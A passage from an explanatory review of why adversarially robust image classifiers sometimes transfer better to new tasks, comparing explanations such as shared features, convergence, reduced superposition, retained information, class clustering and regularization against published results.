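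In the earlier example of hearts and squares, if you alter a square to match the robust network's response to a heart, an ordinary network that uses only four pixels of the outline also responds to it as a heart. If you match the ordinary network's response instead, only its four pixels change, and the robust network responds almost as before, as does another ordinary network that uses four different pixels. This one-way overlap requires entanglement, because a network that relied on the corner pixels wouldn't respond to the first altered square as a heart.

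*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of one-way overlap and describes robust representations as "highly entangled" with those of ordinary networks. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) measured how the overlap depends on the robustness level, using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet at ten values of ε. For each ResNet-50 and each of ten target pictures, they altered 990 other pictures to bring the network's representation of each as close as possible to its representation of the target, changing no colour value by more than 16/255. They showed the targets and altered pictures to twelve other networks, none of them adversarially trained, and calculated the cosine similarity between each network's representations of an altered picture and its target.

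| Other network | ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Vision transformer | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The rows are hard to compare because even unrelated pictures have somewhat similar representations in some networks. But the trend along each row is the same. Slightly robust networks overlap most with the others, and by ε = 5 the average overlap has returned to its starting value.

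Springer and colleagues speculate that this explains why slightly robust networks do well at transfer learning, but they didn't test it. The overlap also doesn't track the accuracy of linear probes very well. At ε = 5, the overlap with VGG16 is the same as at ε = 0, yet the probes that Salman and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 were far more accurate at ε = 5. At ε = 0.5, the overlap is close to its peak, but the average gain in accuracy on the ten datasets other than CIFAR was zero.

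The fall at high ε may also be partly an artefact of the 16/255 limit on changes to the pictures. Small changes have little effect on a very robust network, so the altered pictures may fall short of their targets. Springer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that very robust networks ignore many of the patterns that ordinary networks use. Jones and colleagues set no limit on the changes. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022), a summary of their work, reports that a network's similarity to every other design keeps rising as it becomes more robust. They also used a different measure of similarity, so the limit may not be the only reason the results disagree.

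In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) compared robust and ordinary networks of the same design on unaltered pictures and found very little similarity between them. This looks like a flat contradiction, but they used strong adversarial training. On their ImageNet pictures, each colour value could change by up to 4/255, which for a picture 224 pixels wide and high allows a Euclidean distance of up to about 6, above the highest ε in the table. They also measured whether two networks arrange natural pictures in the same way, and a robust network could arrange them differently while still responding to shapes that contain the ordinary network's patterns.

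A more basic problem is that networks can share patterns because they learned the same task. Most of the twelve networks were trained on ImageNet, so the patterns they share may be the ones that help with ImageNet, and these need not help with recognizing aircraft.

### Do robust networks converge?

Jones and colleagues make the stronger claim that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations, regardless of their design. If they are right, it would hardly matter which robust network an engineer chose for a new task.

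This is hard to test with ordinary photographs. Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails, which seem similar because pictures with ears usually have tails too. The solution is to use the method that Ilyas and colleagues had used to isolate robust features. Altering a picture of a toucan to match the first network's representation of a cat produces a toucan with cat's ears, and the tail detector won't respond to it. Pictures made this way are called inverted pictures. Across nine network designs trained on ImageNet, the average similarity between networks was 0.67 on ordinary pictures and much lower on inverted ones. Robust training raised the similarity.

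Some evidence suggests that the convergence extends across tasks. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) measures how far two networks ignore the same changes to a picture. By this measure, adversarial training made a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100 more alike in every layer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer best from one robust network to another, which also suggests that robust networks share features.

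Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim with four similarity measures and three training sets: ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. They always compared networks that shared a training set and ε.

| What they compared | Result as ε rises |
|---|---|
| Representations of ordinary pictures, ImageNet | More alike on all four measures |
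| Representations of ordinary pictures, the other two sets | Clear trend on only one of the four measures |
| Representations of inverted pictures | More alike on all three sets |
| Predicted labels for ordinary pictures | Less agreement |

The last row is surprising. Robust networks make more mistakes, which leaves them more room to disagree, but Klabunde and colleagues found much less agreement than the differences in accuracy would allow. Differences between the representations didn't explain the disagreement either. On three of the four measures, pictures that two networks labeled differently had slightly more similar representations than pictures they labeled the same.

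So they looked at the final classifier. They took ImageNet networks trained at ε = 3 and replaced the output layer with a linear probe trained on the same thousand classes. The probes were less accurate than the original output layers but agreed with each other more, except for those on ResNet-18. They also agreed more than the original outputs of ordinary networks did.

This partly supports the convergence account, because transfer always involves a new classifier, so disagreement between the old ones need not matter. But the probes relearned the original task, so they don't show that probes for a new task would agree. A new task may also depend on directions that have little effect on these measures of similarity.

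The most common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), shows why. Let each row of A hold one network's activations for a picture, and each row of B the other network's activations for the same picture, with every unit shifted to an average of zero. Then

CKA = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose the first network has two units that compute s and 0.1c, and the second has only one, which computes s. Their CKA is 0.99995, which is as good as identical. But without noise, a probe can read colour perfectly from the first network and not at all from the second. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in real networks, where CKA could miss the deletion of directions that affected probe accuracy.

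Convergence also wouldn't explain why robust networks transfer better or worse than ordinary ones, since networks that are all alike could all be bad at telling aircraft apart. It does predict that different robust designs should transfer about equally well, but their results differ somewhat. When Salman and colleagues fixed ε at 3, designs with higher ImageNet accuracy still did better on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning.

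### Less interference, or fewer features?

If adversarial training reduces superposition, the remaining features should interfere less with one another and be easier to read with a linear probe. This is the most direct way entanglement could affect transfer. This explanation requires that robust networks have less superposition, that this makes the features needed for a new task easier to read, and that the improvement is large enough to matter.

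The evidence on the first step is mixed. Gorton and Lewis found less superposition after adversarial training in small networks, while Bereska and colleagues found that the number of features could go up or down depending on the task and network size.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* shows, in a simple setting, that adversarial training can reduce superposition by making networks discard features. The networks compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Thirty of the features are strong and represent robust features. The other 70 have one-thirtieth of the amplitude, so a small attack can swamp them. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas ordinary networks kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

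In the earlier example of two features in one unit, h = f₁ − f₂, a linear regression on h explains half the variance of each feature. If adversarial training drops f₂ and leaves h = f₁, the regression explains all the variance of f₁ and none of f₂. This removes the interference, but the average variance explained across the two features is still half.

The same holds for any number of features. If the features are uncorrelated, the layer is linear and noiseless, and no unit is redundant, then

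R²₁ + R²₂ + … + R²_d = m

where R²ᵢ is the share of feature i's variance that a linear regression can explain, d is the number of features and m is the number of units. A layer with 20 units has a total of 20 to share out, whether it represents 100 features or 30. Removing superposition can only move readability from some features to others. A new task benefits if it depends on the features that the network kept.

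Elhage and colleagues had predicted that robust networks would perform worse, because making them robust means giving up superposition and representing fewer features.

None of these studies tested transfer, so it remains a guess that less superposition would lead to better probes. There is also some reason to doubt that it would help much. Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate a language model's overlapping features before training probes, and found no consistent benefit. And if robust networks do worse on detailed photographs because they lack features for fine detail, interference isn't needed to explain that loss.

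### More retained information

*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2021) proposes an explanation that doesn't rely on entanglement. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping information that doesn't help distinguish the original classes. Robust networks seem to keep more of this information, which a new task may require.

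Their main evidence is that you can roughly reconstruct a picture from a robust network's representation. Inversion starts from random noise and produces a picture that resembles the original, even if the network never saw that kind of picture in training. The quality is best at an intermediate ε, and details start to disappear at higher values.

"Information" has two meanings here, which is why the paper's title sounds like the opposite claim. Terzi and colleagues show that adversarial training reduces Fisher information, which measures how sharply the representation responds to small changes in the picture. A unit that outputs brightness at a tenth of its original scale responds less sharply, but you can still work out the brightness exactly if there's no noise. Adversarial training reduces the information that would survive noise in the network's weights.

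They then compared a robust ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet at ε = 3, with an ordinary one. They retrained the output layer with the normalization just before it, the output layer with all the normalization layers (which rescale each unit's activations), or the whole network. The table shows the robust network's accuracy minus the ordinary network's, in percentage points.

| New task | Output layer | Output and all normalization layers | Whole network |
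|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | +26.4 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | +13.5 | +3.9 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | +9.1 | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| Aircraft | −2.9 | +0.1 | −4.2 |
| Cars | −9.7 | −6.4 | −1.9 |
| Indoor scenes | −9.8 | −3.5 | −4.8 |
| Birds | −17.7 | +4.9 | −12.8 |
| Dogs | −22.1 | −12.8 | −7.1 |

Terzi and colleagues conclude that robust networks do better on tasks that are far from the original one. The dog task is the closest to the original, since its pictures come from ImageNet. But the tasks in the top three rows also have the smallest pictures, so it is hard to separate the effects of distance and low resolution here.

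I think the paper's other experiments are its most informative results for anyone who suspects that resolution explains everything.

The images in the original and new tasks were all 28 or 32 pixels wide, so none had to be enlarged. A robust network trained on CIFAR-10 still beat an ordinary one by 9.2 points on CIFAR-100, 21.7 on house numbers and 23.9 on handwritten digits. Low resolution therefore can't be the only reason robust networks help.

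The middle column of the table is evidence against the idea that robust networks simply hold more information. On house numbers, a linear probe on the ordinary network reached only 50.5%. Rescaling the activations throughout the network raised this to 91.3%, close to the robust network's 92.2%, even though every other weight before the output layer stayed frozen. The ordinary network could evidently still compute the information the task needed, but its last layer didn't contain that information in a form a linear probe could use.

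*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) describes robust networks in nearly the opposite way, as filters that pick out the parts of a picture that matter for its label. It also reports that transfer from an ordinary network can be more accurate. Both descriptions may be partly right if a robust network keeps large patterns, whether or not the original task needs them, and drops faint ones.

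### Looser classes and broad groups

Terzi and colleagues plotted a robust network's representations of 512 CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions and noticed that the classes mixed more as ε increased, which is another kind of entanglement. Tightly clustered classes usually go with less accurate linear probes, so the looser clusters might explain the transfer gains.

The CIFAR experiments fit this explanation well. The robust network transferred better from ten classes to a hundred, which requires distinctions that ordinary training on ten classes doesn't encourage a network to keep. Transfer from a hundred classes to ten doesn't require such extra distinctions, and there the ordinary network did better by 5.7 points. It also did better, by 84% to 80%, when the ten classes stayed the same but the new pictures came from ImageNet.

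The results on detailed photographs don't fit the entanglement explanation well. Telling car models or bird species apart depends on differences within broad classes, so looser classes should help most on these tasks, but the robust network did worse. Loosening a class isn't enough if the details that distinguish its members are gone. The plots are also weak evidence because the technique used to make them can distort distances.

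Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found that the mixing in a robust network followed the division between animals and vehicles. They removed the non-linear steps from trained networks, leaving a single linear map with one weight vector per class, and measured the cosines between these vectors. In a robust network trained on CIFAR-10, the cosines were close to +1 between two animals or two vehicles and close to −1 between an animal and a vehicle. Ordinary networks didn't show this pattern. The distances between class averages in the intact networks showed a similar pattern, so the effect isn't just a product of removing the non-linear steps.

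A network that groups its classes this way should be good at recognizing a new kind of animal as an animal. Bai and colleagues tested this by training networks on some members of each broad group and testing them on others, and they report that stronger clustering helped. But the broad groups were the same in training and testing, so this is an easier problem than learning new classes. Clustering should also make members of the same group harder to tell apart. Although the clustering account isn't stated in terms of entanglement, moving cats and dogs closer together makes those two classes more entangled in the sense of Frosst and colleagues.

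### Regularization without robustness

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* that the benefit of adversarial training comes from regularization rather than from robustness itself. Regularization is anything that restricts which functions a network can learn, and adversarial training is one of many forms of it.

Part of their argument is that robustness and transfer can depend on different inputs. An attack can change a picture into one that would not occur naturally. A network's behaviour on such pictures determines how robust it is, but does not affect its accuracy on natural pictures from a new task. So in principle either robustness or transfer can change without the other.

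Their theorem concerns a relative measure:

relative transfer loss = (lowest loss on the new task with frozen features) − (loss on the original task)

This can't exceed the largest difference between the two tasks that any permitted set of features could produce. Regularization narrows the range of permitted sets, so it can lower that limit but not raise it. Xu and colleagues also prove that adversarial training narrows this range under certain conditions.

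The trouble is that a network can improve its relative score by getting worse at the original task. In the extreme case, features that never change give chance performance on both tasks, and the difference between the two may be small. The experiments use a relative measure too:

(new accuracy − original accuracy) for the regularized network, minus the same difference for an ordinary one

As ε rose from 0 to 3, the ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues trained lost 13.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 5.6 points on the ten datasets other than CIFAR. By the relative measure, that is a 7.4-point improvement in transfer.

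The experiments are still useful because they separate regularization from robustness. Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested linear probes on house numbers or CIFAR-10. When they varied the penalty on the output layer, relative transfer rose as robustness fell, with a correlation of about −0.9. Shrinking or blurring the ImageNet training pictures also improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10 while making the networks less robust. Rotating or shifting the pictures had no obvious effect, as they expected from their theory. They report that simple regularization sometimes also beat ordinary and adversarial training on plain accuracy.

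The blurring result fits the resolution hypothesis particularly well. A network that can't rely on fine detail during training has to learn coarser patterns, which make up most of what CIFAR images contain.

### Checking the predictions

The explanations differ less in their predictions than one would hope. Some entries below are inferences, because few of the researchers stated predictions for all three cases.

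| Explanation | Linear probe or fine-tuning | Fine-grained tasks | Rising ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | Larger gain with a probe | No clear prediction | Gain is largest where overlap is largest |
| Convergence | Probes on different designs behave alike | No clear prediction | Designs differ less |
| Less interference | Larger gain with a probe | Gain only if the network kept the features | Gain until useful features disappear |
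| More retained information | Larger gain with a probe | Gain only if details survive | Gain until details disappear |
| Clustering by broad group | Larger gain with a probe | Loss, even at low resolution | Growing gain on broad classes, growing loss on fine ones |
| Regularization | Theory covers only frozen features | No clear prediction | Accuracy on new tasks improves relative to the original task |

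Fine-tuning shrinks the gains of robust networks, but this doesn't help much to choose between explanations. Nearly all of them predict it, since fine-tuning can repair almost any shortcoming of the last layer. The losses are stronger evidence, because they can persist after fine-tuning. If robust networks did worse on detailed photographs only because the last layer could not read out their features, fine-tuning should close the gap, but the network that Terzi and colleagues fine-tuned still trailed the ordinary one on dogs, scenes and birds. On birds, though, retraining the normalization layers cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 53.6% to 24.0%, so the training settings may have suited some tasks badly.

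*Fine-grained tasks.* Clustering predicts that robust networks do worse on cars and birds, but it can't explain why they did better than ordinary networks on all twelve datasets when Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures. Shrinking doesn't change which birds belong to the same species or which species are similar. The interference and information accounts are consistent with this result, but only because they allow for either outcome, depending on which features the network kept.

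The regularization explanation most accurately predicts what happens as ε rises. The gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the ten datasets other than CIFAR shrank from 8.6 points at ε = 0 to 4.4 at ε = 1 and 1.2 at ε = 3, then reversed at ε = 5. But this doesn't show which network will be more accurate. The shared-patterns explanation is less accurate, because a single peak in overlap can't explain why probes do best near ε = 3 on CIFAR and near ε = 0.05 on the other datasets.

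Salman and colleagues proposed that the best ε varies because some tasks have finer differences between their classes than others. None of the measures of entanglement takes this into account. The proposed explanation needs only a difference in the scale of the patterns networks use, with ordinary networks relying partly on faint, fine patterns and robust networks on larger ones.

This explanation works whether the faint patterns are parts of larger shapes or unrelated quirks. In the example of hearts and squares, blurring the picture could erase a signal in four pixels of the outline as easily as one in four pixels of the corner. To test whether entanglement also matters, researchers could train one set of networks on pictures whose faint patterns are parts of the shapes and another on pictures where they lie elsewhere. The patterns would need to be equally strong and equally predictive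 in both. If robust training improved transfer equally in both sets of networks, entanglement between robust and non-robust features would not be the cause.
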